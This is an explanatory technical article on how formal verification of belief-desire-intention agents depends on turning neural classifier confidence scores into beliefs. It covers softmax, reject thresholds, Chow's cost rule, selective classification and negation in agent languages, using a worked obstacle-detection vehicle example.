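# Turning neural classifier confidence into the beliefs of a verified agent

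## What does a proof about an agent's decisions assume about its beliefs?

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that decide for themselves what to do and when, such as driverless cars, unmanned aircraft and satellites that hold their own course. Many of them divide the work between a neural network and a symbolic program. The neural network, a statistical model trained on labelled examples, takes in camera images and scores what they might show. A perception layer turns those scores into plain statements such as "obstacle". The symbolic program, made of explicit rules that an engineer can read, takes those statements as its beliefs and decides what to do.

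Engineers like this arrangement because they can formally verify the symbolic half, which means proving by logic or exhaustive search that its decisions always satisfy a stated property. No comparable proof exists that a network always distinguishes a shadow from a fallen branch, because neither has a formal definition. A proof about the whole vehicle is therefore weakest where the two halves meet, and how weak it is there depends on what the proof assumes about beliefs.

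### Beliefs, goals and plans

The symbolic half is usually a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, whose vocabulary comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) defines beliefs as what the agent takes to be true of the world, which may be incomplete or inaccurate. Desires are the states the agent aims to bring about, and they may conflict with one another. Intentions are a mutually consistent set of desires that the agent has adopted for active pursuit.

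In the programming languages that follow this model, an agent has a belief base (a set of discrete statements), a set of goals, and a library of plans that a programmer wrote in advance. Each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is an event, such as a new goal or a new belief. The guard lists what the agent must and must not believe for the plan to apply. The body is the sequence of steps to carry out. Beliefs are used mostly in the guards, which check only whether a statement is in the belief base, not how strong the evidence for it is.

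Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, place such an agent at the top of a stack, with continuous control systems below it and hardware at the bottom. In an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot flies the plane, and the agent intervenes only to change the destination or handle a fault. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, describe a similar division for robots in nuclear sites, where a BDI agent makes the executive decisions and neural networks are used for narrower tasks such as classifying images.

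The split makes the search smaller because a vehicle's speed and position can take endlessly many values, whereas the agent's choices depend on a limited number of discrete situations. The agent rarely uses a sensor reading directly. If a choice depends on whether a reading crosses a threshold, another component checks the reading and passes on a yes or a no. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes a satellite controller in which a fuel pressure of 65.3 belongs to the control side, "a thruster is broken" belongs to the agent's side, and a separate "abstraction engine" translates between them. A pressure limit is easy to specify, but deciding whether a camera image shows an obstacle usually takes a neural network.

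### The obstacle-and-path agent

A very small example comes from Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a later overview that shares its title with the 2013 article. The agent has two plans: if it believes there is an obstacle, stop; if it believes there is a path, follow it. The perception layer can deliver two statements, `obstacle` and `path`, and the agent sends its choice to a control system that does the stopping or the path-following. Dennis gives the plans in words. With a goal called `drive` as their common trigger, a programmer might write them like this:

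```
+!drive : { B obstacle } <- stop;
+!drive : { B path }     <- follow_path;
```

Here `+!drive` is the trigger (the agent has acquired the goal), the braces hold the guard, and `B` stands for "believes". The property to prove is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. A model checker, a program that explores every possible behaviour of another program, runs the agent through all four combinations of the two statements being present or absent.

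| Beliefs held | Obstacle plan listed first | Path plan listed first |
|---|---|---|
| neither | no plan applies | no plan applies |
| `obstacle` | stop | stop |
| `path` | follow the path | follow the path |
| `obstacle` and `path` | stop | follow the path: property violated |

The two orderings differ only in the last row. Both guards succeed there, so the choice depends on the plans' priority. By default, the agent language that Dennis and Farwer present in *Gwendolen* takes the first applicable plan in the list. If the programmer puts the plans in the wrong order, the vehicle drives on even though it has detected an obstacle. Dennis describes such errors, where the program mishandles several events at once, as typical of what the method finds.

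With only four combinations, a careful reader would spot the mistake unaided, but twenty statements give more than a million, and the combination can change after every action. Fisher and colleagues report a subtler bug in a satellite agent, which they found when an attempted proof failed. If the satellite received a message to move to a new position while it was recovering from a broken fuel line, its goals and plans could interact so that it tried to reach two places at once.

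### GWENDOLEN, AJPF and the belief operator

Dennis and Farwer created GWENDOLEN to test a toolkit for building agent languages and wrote that they did not intend it for actual programming, but it was later used for that. GWENDOLEN is one of the main languages in the 2024 release of the toolkit and its model checker, documented in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024). *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) describes a vehicle agent in GWENDOLEN, and *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) uses the language for the one robot module that makes high-level decisions.

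The model checker is Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), an extension of NASA's Java PathFinder. It runs the agent program on a modified Java virtual machine that records the points where a run could have gone differently, then goes back and tries the alternatives. It generally checks the property at the end of each reasoning cycle, and if a run violates the property, it returns that run as a counterexample. Because AJPF executes the agent's own code, the result applies to the program that will drive the vehicle, not to a simplified model of it. AJPF is not fast, as Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) acknowledge in *Model checking agent programming languages*. The camera and the road cannot run inside a Java virtual machine, so a simulated environment supplies the agent's beliefs at random. Run-time monitors can check later whether the real environment matches the simulation's assumptions.

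Properties for AJPF combine temporal logic, in which □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", with operators for the agent's beliefs (B), goals (G), intentions (I) and actions (A). In that notation the obstacle property could read:

□( B(car, obstacle) ⇒ ◇ A(car, stop) )

At every moment, if the car agent believes `obstacle`, it eventually performs the action `stop`.

The operator B means much less than the English verb "believe". By the 2011 definition, B(car, obstacle) is true exactly when `obstacle` follows from the agent's internal state under the agent language's own rule of consequence. In the simplest case in GWENDOLEN, this means that the belief base contains a matching entry. Dennis and colleagues call such operators shallow and liken them to special predicates. The definition does not require a belief to be true, justified or likely. A separate operator for percepts, P(obstacle),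 is true when `obstacle` holds in the environment. During verification that environment is simulated, so neither P nor B shows whether there is an obstacle on the real road.

GWENDOLEN gives programmers some room to handle unreliable percepts. A percept first creates an intention to add a belief, labelled with its source. Dennis and Farwer mention plans that account for the information's reliability as one use of this step. Without such plans, the percept becomes a belief.

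### Believing there is an obstacle, and there being one

The proved property is a conditional about the belief base. It holds whatever the camera saw, and a conditional is true whenever its condition is false. Setting the belief beside the state of the road gives four cases:

| | Agent believes `obstacle` | Agent does not believe `obstacle` |
|---|---|---|
| **Obstacle present** | Proof holds. The agent tries to stop. **Crash possible** if the brakes fail or the belief came too late. | Proof holds, because its condition is false. The agent may drive on. **Crash likely.** |
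| **No obstacle present** | Proof holds. The vehicle stops for nothing. | Proof holds. The vehicle drives on, rightly. |

The top right cell is the one that perception can fill. The network scores a fallen branch as a shadow, no belief arises, and the agent follows the path into the branch. AJPF has even explored this run. It is the combination in which the agent believes `path` and not `obstacle`, and there following the path is the correct decision. (GWENDOLEN distinguishes an agent that believes there is no obstacle from one that merely lacks the belief, but the condition of the property is false either way.)

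Traditional verification of a safety property tries to show □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues (2018) deliberately replace this with □B¬bad, that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening, and they state that the guarantees concern the system's decisions and not its external effects. Some properties relate one belief to another. For an unmanned aircraft, Fisher and colleagues translated a rule of the air into the requirement that if the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, it believes that its own direction is to the right.

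They give two reasons for verifying an agent's choices only against its beliefs. First, nobody can model the real world precisely enough to say for certain what an action will do. Second, people judge one another similarly, counting conduct as safe if the person competently made the safest choice given the information available. Aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot means well, whereas an engineer can inspect an agent's choices. On this view, a rescue robot that decides as well as it can but misses a survivor under rubble is not incorrect.

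That defence clears only the agent program, and the survivor is still under the rubble. Fisher and colleagues distinguish whether the system chooses correctly given its beliefs from how accurate those beliefs are, and they address only the first. This separation was easier to accept when the beliefs came from an instrument such as a pressure gauge. In *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty*, Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu (2025) consider beliefs that either hold or do not to be too weak a model when a machine-learning algorithm produces them. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes the verification of relatively simple decisions in well-understood systems as a popular topic, and lists uncertainty about the environment among the remaining difficulties.

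Getting from belief to fact takes an extra premise. Dennis and colleagues (2018) show this with a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a trapped person. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot really finds the person, they had to add three assumptions: that the person stays put, that the robot is always in the square where it believes itself to be, and one they call "correct_sensors", that the robot believes it sees a human if and only if the two are in the same square. With all three in place, an automatic prover completed the argument. For the vehicle, the same step looks like this:

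1. Proved of the agent: □( B(car, obstacle) ⇒ ◇ A(car, stop) )
2. Assumed of perception: □( obstacle ⇒ B(car, obstacle) )
3. Therefore: □( obstacle ⇒ ◇ A(car, stop) )

Line 2 is only half of "correct_sensors". The other half, that the agent believes `obstacle` only when there is one, prevents needless stops but isn't needed to prove line 3. Line 2 is hard for a neural network to satisfy because the □ allows no exceptions. A single missed obstacle in a million images makes line 2 false, and the argument for line 3 then no longer holds. Misses may also be more common in some conditions than in others. Archibald and colleagues give the example of a robotic submarine inspecting a pipeline on the seabed. As it moves farther from the seabed, it can see more at once, but its vision algorithm becomes less accurate.

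### Logits, softmax and confidence

The network itself deals in numbers. Suppose that it sorts each camera image into one of three classes: obstacle, shadow or clear road. Its last layer produces one number per class, the logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale; a larger logit means only that the network favours that class more. The softmax function turns them into positive scores that sum to one. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, its score is

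pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the classes. For one image the calculation might go as follows.

| Class | Logit z | exp(z) | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| obstacle | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.77 |
| shadow | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.17 |
| clear road | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.06 |

The network predicts "obstacle" with a confidence of 0.77, the largest of its scores. A perception layer with a threshold of 0.7 would give the agent the belief `obstacle`, while one with a threshold of 0.9 would not. The proof in AJPF does not establish which threshold is right.

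Suppose the same network is given an image of a real obstacle in poor light and produces the logits 1.0, 3.0 and 0.5. The scores are 0.11 for obstacle, 0.82 for shadow and 0.07 for clear road, so the network misclassifies the obstacle as a shadow, with higher confidence than it had for the first image. Errors like this are counted in the top right cell.

Softmax guarantees only that the scores are positive and sum to one, which makes them look like probabilities. Doubling the logits of the first image, to 6, 3 and 1, raises the confidence from 0.77 to 0.95, although the ranking is the same and there is no new information about the road. An image that fits none of the three classes still gets three scores that sum to one.

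A network is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct. Researchers have several measures of how far a real network is from being calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated network would get one in five of those predictions wrong. Some of these errors would be missed obstacles, and line 2 of the argument holds only if no obstacles are missed.

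## How are a network's scores cut into facts, and where should the cut lie?

A guard in the agent's program tests whether `obstacle` is in the belief base, so the perception layer must either turn a score such as 0.77 into a statement or abstain. Engineers use several rules for this, and the rules can give different results for the same image. Choosing between them requires deciding how serious each kind of mistake is.

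### Rules for cutting scores

The simplest rule is to believe the class with the largest score. This always produces a belief, even a poorly supported one. With three classes, a score just above one third can be enough.

Adding a threshold lets the perception layer abstain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard form, in which a prediction is rejected if its confidence is at or below the threshold and accepted otherwise. Driving software uses such thresholds. TIER IV's *CenterPoint TensorRT* documents a detector that finds objects in laser scans and, by default, ignores any detected object scoring below 0.4. According to the documentation of a closely related detector, the Autoware Foundation's *lidar centerpoint*, a field named `existence_probability` holds the network's classification confidence, not a probability.

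A yes-or-no statement such as `obstacle` can have two thresholds. The perception layer marks the statement true if the network's score is above the upper threshold, marks it false if the score is below the lower one, and leaves it undecided in between. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) sorts a robot's statements into certainly true, certainly false and uncertain, and the robot gathers more information when its plan depends on an uncertain one.

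Other designers use the margin, the distance between the two largest scores. The scores 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11 have the same maximum as 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27, but the top two are nearly equal only in the first case. Hendrickx and colleagues associate a small margin with ambiguity, where the input lies between known classes, and a low top score with novelty, where it resembles none of them. With only two classes, the margin adds no information because the larger score determines the smaller.

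Thresholds can also differ by class. NVIDIA's object detection software, for example, stores a separate confidence threshold for each class in *NvDsInferParseDetectionParams*. Separate thresholds help when a network is more accurate on some classes than others, or when some mistakes are more serious, but Hendrickx and colleagues point out that setting several thresholds takes more data and computation.

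The table below applies these rules to the two images from the previous section. The first image scored 0.77 for obstacle, 0.17 for shadow and 0.06 for clear road. The dark image, which shows a real obstacle in poor light, scored 0.11, 0.82 and 0.07.

| Rule | First image | Dark image (a real obstacle) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest score wins | obstacle | shadow |
| Largest score must exceed 0.8 | abstain | shadow |
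| Largest score must lead by at least 0.5 | obstacle | shadow |
| Thresholds per class: 0.7 for obstacle, 0.95 for the others | obstacle | abstain |
| Obstacle score only: assert at 0.8, deny at 0.002 | abstain | abstain |

Three of the five rules accept "shadow" for the dark image, so the agent may drive into the obstacle. The other two abstain, and both require stronger evidence to rule out an obstacle than to report one.

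Some planners keep a set of possible states of the world instead of committing to a single answer. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) and *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) start with the most probable state and add more until their total probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the set for the first image would contain obstacle and shadow, whose probabilities add up to 0.94. A guard that tests single statements could use such a set only if the programmer gave the set a name, such as `obstacle_or_shadow`.

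### Why one class always wins

Softmax scores depend only on the differences between the logits. Subtracting 7 from each logit of the first image changes 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5 to −4.0, −5.5 and −6.5, but the scores are still 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06, because the factor exp(−7) cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula. The scores therefore would not show whether an object, such as a mattress on the road, had produced low logits for every class.

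*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) describes softmax as a map onto the probability simplex, which is the set of all lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Softmax therefore cannot output (0, 0, 0), which would mean "none of these", and lowering one class's score always raises the total of the others.

A designer can therefore add a fourth class, "unknown", and train the network on examples of it, but such examples are hard to find. Hendrickx and colleagues mention simulating them, which works if the simulated inputs represent the novelties that the network will receive. Santillana (2026) had real examples for one of the three datasets used in *VX-One*, a small network that classifies computer files and network traffic as malicious or not. The file collection included 2.19 million training files with no known label, which served as the "unknown"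 class. The two traffic datasets had no such examples, so there the system abstains when the largest score falls below a threshold. Removing the unknown option raised macro-F1, a measure of classification quality averaged over the classes, by up to 11.2 points.

The score for a trained "unknown" class is still part of the same total as the scores for the other classes. When an object is unlike anything in the training data, including the examples of "unknown", the network can still assign most of that total to "shadow".

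Scoring each statement separately avoids the shared total. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns each logit into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so `obstacle` and `path` can both score low. But a low score for `obstacle` is not enough to tell whether the road is empty or the network failed to recognise what is on it.

### What agent programmers have published

The literature on BDI agents gives little guidance on which rule to use. Agiollo and Omicini searched five bibliographic services and selected 98 papers that combine machine learning with BDI or similar agents. Only eight use machine learning for sensing, mostly to identify objects. Three express the resulting beliefs in an agent programming language, Jason or GOAL, where a plan's guard could test them. The other five use vectors or ordinary text.

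Another seven papers concern belief revision, in which an agent reconciles new information with what it already believes. Most of these convert sensor outputs into beliefs but do not deal with conflicts between beliefs. Forty-six papers are about representing beliefs, often as text that a large language model processes.

Agiollo and Omicini call converting uncertain network outputs into reliable beliefs "non-trivial" and leave it to future research. They suggest using probabilistic logics, or paraconsistent logics, which tolerate contradictions. They also found no framework for connecting advanced machine-learned sensing to Jason and similar languages. They read only the first five pages of results for each query, so they may have missed some work, though probably not a large body of it.

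*An ML-BDI Reasoner to Support Crime Investigation in Digital Forensics* (Deconto, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, which uses sensor data to estimate whether people were in a room. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, sends its prediction and confidence to a Jason agent. The agent accepts the prediction when the confidence is high, and otherwise falls back on hand-written rules or abstains. The paper does not state how high the confidence must be. In ten runs with simulated sensor failures, the agent intervened about 210 times per run and was right in roughly 75% of those cases.

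In every run, the agent gave more correct answers than the forest made errors, so some of the predictions the agent set aside must already have been right. How many it sets aside depends on the cutoff for "high", which the paper does not give.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for placing the cut predates BDI agents and comes from Chow's 1957 and 1970 work on pattern recognition. Suppose a right answer has a loss of 0, any wrong answer has a loss of 1, and abstaining has a loss of c. Let p be the probability of the most likely class.

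- Accepting that class costs 1 − p on average, because it is wrong with probability 1 − p.
- Abstaining always costs c.

Accepting the most probable class has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 1 − p < c, so the perception layer should accept it when p > 1 − c and otherwise abstain. Accepting any other class would have a higher expected loss because that class is more likely to be wrong.

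In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) also write out the rule for a yes-or-no question. If p is now the probability of "yes", the answer is yes when p > 1 − c, no when p < c, and an abstention in between. With c = 0.2, the cuts are 0.8 and 0.2. They assume that c, the penalty for abstaining, is below 0.5. A coin toss between two classes is wrong half the time, so its average penalty is 0.5, and abstaining with a higher penalty would never be better than guessing.

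They also observe that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. With a cut at 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A network's scores can be inaccurate over most of their range and still produce the right decision, as long as each one is on the correct side of the cut.

Weighting false positives and false negatives equally is wrong for the vehicle, however. The dark image has an obstacle score of 0.11, which is below the 0.2 threshold, so the perception layer would record that there is no obstacle.

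### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Suppose that a false alarm, which makes the vehicle stop for nothing, costs 1. A missed obstacle costs 100, and abstaining costs 0.2, perhaps because the vehicle slows down and looks again. The units are arbitrary and only the ratios matter. Let p be the probability of an obstacle, and let `clear` be the belief that there is none, whether the camera has seen a shadow or an empty road. The average costs are then:

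- assert `obstacle`: (1 − p) × 1
- assert `clear`: p × 100
- abstain: 0.2

Asserting `obstacle` has no greater expected loss than abstaining when 1 − p ≤ 0.2, which means p ≥ 0.8. Asserting `clear` has no greater expected loss than abstaining when 100p ≤ 0.2, which means p ≤ 0.002. Between 0.002 and 0.8, the perception layer should abstain. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, derives the general rule, which also allows correct answers to carry a loss and the loss from abstaining to depend on the true class.

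| Probability of an obstacle | Cost of `obstacle` | Cost of `clear` | Cost of abstaining | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.2 | `clear` |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.2 | abstain |
| 0.11 (dark image) | 0.89 | 11 | 0.2 | abstain |
| 0.77 (first image) | 0.23 | 77 | 0.2 | abstain |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 95 | 0.2 | `obstacle` |

For the dark image, a rule that uses only the largest score accepts "shadow" at 0.82. If the scores are true probabilities, that decision has an average loss of 11, which is 55 times the loss from abstaining. Santillana warns that when losses are unequal, cutting on the largest score can miss the decision with the lowest average loss.

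The penalty for each kind of mistake affects only one cut. If the penalty for a missed obstacle were 1,000, the lower cut would fall to 0.0002 and the upper one would stay at 0.8. The penalty for abstaining affects both. If it fell to 0.05 instead, the cuts would move to 0.0005 and 0.95, and the perception layer would abstain more often.

Abstaining is worthwhile only if its penalty is low enough. With these error penalties, Hu's formulas give a limit of (1 × 100)/(1 + 100), or about 0.99. At that limit, the two cuts meet at about 0.0099. If the penalty for abstaining is any higher, the perception layer does best to assert `obstacle` above that single value and `clear` below it. Santillana uses the same formula for the single cut when detecting attacks on a computer network. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cut is 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.091.

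The lower cut requires a much larger difference between logits than the upper one. A probability of 0.002 means odds of 499 to 1 against an obstacle, so in a network with only two outputs, the logit for `clear` would have to exceed the logit for `obstacle` by 6.2. To assert `obstacle` at 0.8, the `obstacle` logit only has to be 1.4 higher than the `clear` logit.

All of this treats p as a true probability, but a network's score is only an estimate of one. Hendrickx and colleagues consider Chow's rule inappropriate for estimated scores. They prefer a method that counts the true and false alarms each threshold produces on data, then picks the threshold that suits the penalties for each outcome. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) argues that errors in the estimates make Chow's single threshold suboptimal, and reports better results on remote-sensing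 images with a separate threshold for each class.

The penalties for errors and abstentions are uncertain too. Hu remarks that an application may supply the penalties for errors, but that those for abstaining are generally unknown. If the agent looks again after abstaining, an engineer can at least compare the resources this takes with how much uncertainty it removes. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* reports that each information-gathering action removed about 29% of the remaining uncertainty.

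### Two plans that test the same belief

The penalty for a false alarm depends on what the agent does about it, but the belief base holds a single `obstacle` belief that all plans share. Suppose the vehicle has another plan, which readies the brakes so that they respond faster. Doing this needlessly is a minor nuisance, with a penalty of 0.25. If the penalty for abstaining is still 0.2, the upper cut for this plan is 1 − 0.2/0.25 = 0.2, while the cut for the stopping plan remains 0.8.

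When the classifier's score for an obstacle is 0.77, the vehicle should ready its brakes but not yet stop. A single `obstacle` belief that triggers both actions can't produce this behaviour. If the perception layer asserts the belief only at scores of 0.8 or more, the brakes are not ready in time. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 makes the vehicle stop far too often, and about four in five of the stops at scores just above 0.2 are unnecessary.

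The lower cut has the same problem. Driving on into something unseen might carry a loss of 10 at walking pace and 1,000 at motorway speed, which would put the cut for `clear` at 0.02 and 0.0002 respectively.

One solution is to use two statements, such as `obstacle_possible` at 0.2 and `obstacle` at 0.8. This keeps the guards simple, but each added statement can double the number of combinations the model checker has to explore. Another solution is to send the agent the confidence itself, as Deconto and colleagues do, and let each plan apply its own cut. An engineer can then read the cuts in the agent program, but the belief base now holds a quantity with many possible values, which the perception layer was meant to prevent.

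*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* includes a method that sets the cut by searching for the largest set of probable states for which a plan still exists, instead of fixing the threshold beforehand.

### Coverage and selective risk

Someone who can't put a price on mistakes may still be able to say how many are acceptable. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, take this approach because meaningful costs are often hard to find, and give the disengagement of an autopilot as an example. They describe a classifier that can abstain by its coverage, the share of inputs on which it does not abstain, and its selective risk, the error rate among those inputs. Let g(x) be 1 if the classifier accepts input x and 0 if it abstains, and let ℓ(x) be 1 if its prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

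coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(x) g(x)] / E[g(x)]

where E stands for the average over all inputs. If the perception layer accepts 800 of 1,000 images and is wrong about 16 of them, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if wrong predictions tend to have lower scores. The reduction in risk therefore depends on how the scores rank the inputs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with an ideal one that ranks every right prediction above every wrong one. If the ideal classifier is right on 90% of all inputs, it makes no errors at any coverage up to 90%, and at 95% coverage its accuracy is 0.90/0.95, or about 94.7%. Real classifiers fall short of this partly because they rank some wrong predictions above right ones, and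 partly because some inputs are inherently ambiguous.

Geifman and El-Yaniv ranked a network's predictions by two scores, the largest softmax score and Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate at 60% coverage was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with dropout, so a softmax score can be useful for ranking predictions even if it is a poor probability.

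Selective risk counts all errors equally, whether they are false alarms or missed obstacles. In the example of 800 accepted images, 16 false alarms would give a total loss of 16, while 16 missed obstacles would give a total loss of 1,600.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

An error rate of 2% on a test set might be luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for this. It takes a trained network and a set of labelled images held out from training. The user chooses a target for the selective risk, and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. The method then works as follows:

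1. Sort the held-out images by confidence.
2. Try the confidence of the middle image as the threshold. Count the accepted images, m, and the errors among them, k.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more images. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat with the half of the range that remains, until the search has narrowed to one threshold.

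The bound in step 3 is the value of b that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of m. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer among m images if the true error rate is b. If the true rate were higher than b, a result this good would have a probability below δ.

When there are no errors, only one term is left and the equation becomes (1 − b)ᵐ = δ. The number of accepted images needed is m = ln δ / ln(1 − b), rounded up. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Showing an error rate below 1% takes 299 accepted images with no errors, and showing one below 0.2% takes 1,497. If there is one error, showing a rate below 1% takes 473 accepted images instead of 299.

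These figures apply to a threshold chosen before looking at the images. The search tries several thresholds on the same images, and any of them could do well by chance, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ by the number of trials. With 5,000 images there are 13 trials, and the number of error-free images required rises from 299 to 554.

They ran the method with δ = 0.001 on ImageNet and on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred. The table gives the coverage that remained on separate test images.

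| Task | Coverage at a 2% error target | Coverage at a 5% error target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21% | 45% |
| ImageNet, first guess must be right | 26% | 49% |
| ImageNet, right class among five guesses | 59% | 88% |

The error rate on the test images stayed within the calculated bound in every case. But on the harder tasks, the network has to abstain on most inputs to keep the error rate low, which a moving vehicle can't do for long.

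The guarantee assumes that images seen in use come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. It also bounds only the overall error rate, and Geifman and El-Yaniv leave separate control of false positives and false negatives to future work. For the vehicle, an engineer can apply the same formula to one belief at a time. Suppose the lower threshold is fixed and the perception layer asserts `clear` on 1,497 held-out images, none of which contains an obstacle. Then, with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.2% of its `clear` beliefs are wrong. The cut at 0.002 should do at least as well if the scores are true probabilities.

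Even this result can mislead when obstacles are rare. If one image in 1,000 contains an obstacle, a perception layer that always asserts `clear` is wrong only 0.1% of the time, yet it misses every obstacle. The proof assumes that the agent believes `obstacle` whenever there is one, so this assumption has to be tested on images that contain obstacles. If the perception layer asserts `clear` on none of 299 such images, the engineer can conclude at 95% confidence that it asserts `clear` for fewer than 1% of obstacles. But it may have abstained on many of those images, and when it abstains, the agent doesn't believe `obstacle` either.

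## What should the agent believe when the network abstains?

When the perception layer abstains, the vehicle is still moving and the agent still has to choose a plan. Its choice depends on how the perception layer records the abstention and on what the guards test.

### No belief, a denial and an explicit unknown

After an image is processed, the belief base may contain nothing about obstacles, a denial such as `clear`, or an explicit unknown such as `obstacle_unknown`. The explicit unknown records that the perception layer processed the image but could not determine whether there was an obstacle.

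Unless the programmer specifies otherwise, the agent forms no belief about obstacles when the network abstains. But it also has no such belief when the camera has failed or the first image has not arrived. An explicit "unknown" belief distinguishes abstention from these other cases.

Many programs treat whatever is missing from the belief base as false. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* calls this the closed-world assumption, under which an agent may conclude that a statement is false if it cannot derive that the statement is true. Under the open-world assumption, the agent may not draw that conclusion. The closed-world assumption works for a railway timetable, where an unlisted train does not run, but not for a camera, which can easily miss something that is there.

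Logic programs traditionally treat "not F" in a similar way. They assume "not F" unless there is sufficient evidence to the contrary, as Alferes, Pereira and Przymusinski explain in *Strong and Explicit Negation in Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Logic Programming*. A rule that lets people cross a railway line when "not train" holds therefore also lets them cross without looking. In *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991) considered it an important limitation that such programs could not deal directly with incomplete information, and they added a second negation that needs its own evidence.

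### The same symbol in Jason and GWENDOLEN

The agent language Jason has both negations. `not obstacle` succeeds when the agent cannot prove `obstacle` from its beliefs, which is negation as failure. `~obstacle` succeeds only when the agent can prove that there is no obstacle, which is strong negation. A guard can combine them to detect an open question:

| Belief base contains | `~obstacle` | `not obstacle` | `not obstacle & not ~obstacle` |
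|---|---|---|---|
| `obstacle` | fails | fails | fails |
| `~obstacle` | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| neither | fails | succeeds | succeeds |

Jason does not stop an agent from holding both `obstacle` and `~obstacle`, for example when two sources disagree.

*Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) defines the tilde in GWENDOLEN as negation by failure, so `~B obstacle` means only that the agent does not believe `obstacle`. The tilde has a different meaning in Jason, and a programmer who carries it over from there replaces a test for evidence that the road is clear with a test for a lack of evidence of an obstacle. To record a denial in GWENDOLEN, the programmer can introduce a separate belief such as `clear`. The model checker treats `clear` and `obstacle` as unrelated unless the programmer connects them.

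### A verified plan that drives on

Suppose a programmer simplifies the vehicle's two plans:

```
+!drive : { B obstacle }  <- stop;
+!drive : { ~B obstacle } <- follow_path;
```

This version looks better than the original. Exactly one plan applies at any time, so the order of the plans no longer matters and the agent always has a plan. The new version also satisfies the earlier property that the agent tries to stop if it believes there is an obstacle, so it would pass verification in AJPF.

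The dark image contains a real obstacle, which the network scores at 0.11. The perception layer asserts `obstacle` at 0.8 or above and denies it at 0.002 or below, so it abstains. Nothing enters the belief base, so `~B obstacle` succeeds and the vehicle follows the path into the obstacle.

The lower threshold has no effect on this agent, which does the same thing at 0.11 as at 0.001. It treats every score below 0.8 as a free road. That includes the first image, where the probability of an obstacle is 0.77 and the expected loss from driving on is 77. If abstaining made the vehicle slow down and look again, the expected loss would be 0.2. With only two possible actions, the threshold should be where the expected losses of the two errors are equal, at about 0.0099. An engineer who keeps 0.8 because they expect a cautious range below it has set the threshold about 80 times too high.

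The original agent follows the path only if it believes `path`, but it also has a problem, because no plan applies if the perception layer abstains on both statements. In that case, GWENDOLEN raises a "problem goal" event (Dennis, 2017, *Gwendolen Semantics*). If no plan handles the event, the agent continues its reasoning cycle in case a plan becomes applicable later. Meanwhile it sends no new command, so a control system already following the path may continue to do so.

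An abstention can even cause the agent to delete a belief. In each reasoning cycle, GWENDOLEN compares the beliefs that came from perception with the current percepts. If a belief no longer has a matching percept, the agent forms an intention to remove it. An object that scores 0.95 in one image and 0.77 in the next can therefore make the vehicle stop and then set off again.

EASS, the variant of GWENDOLEN that Ferrando and colleagues use for vehicles, has the opposite risk because a separate component adds and removes beliefs by explicit commands. If an abstention triggers neither command, the old belief stays, and an outdated `clear` is more dangerous than an outdated `obstacle`.

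### How the search robot comes to call a square empty

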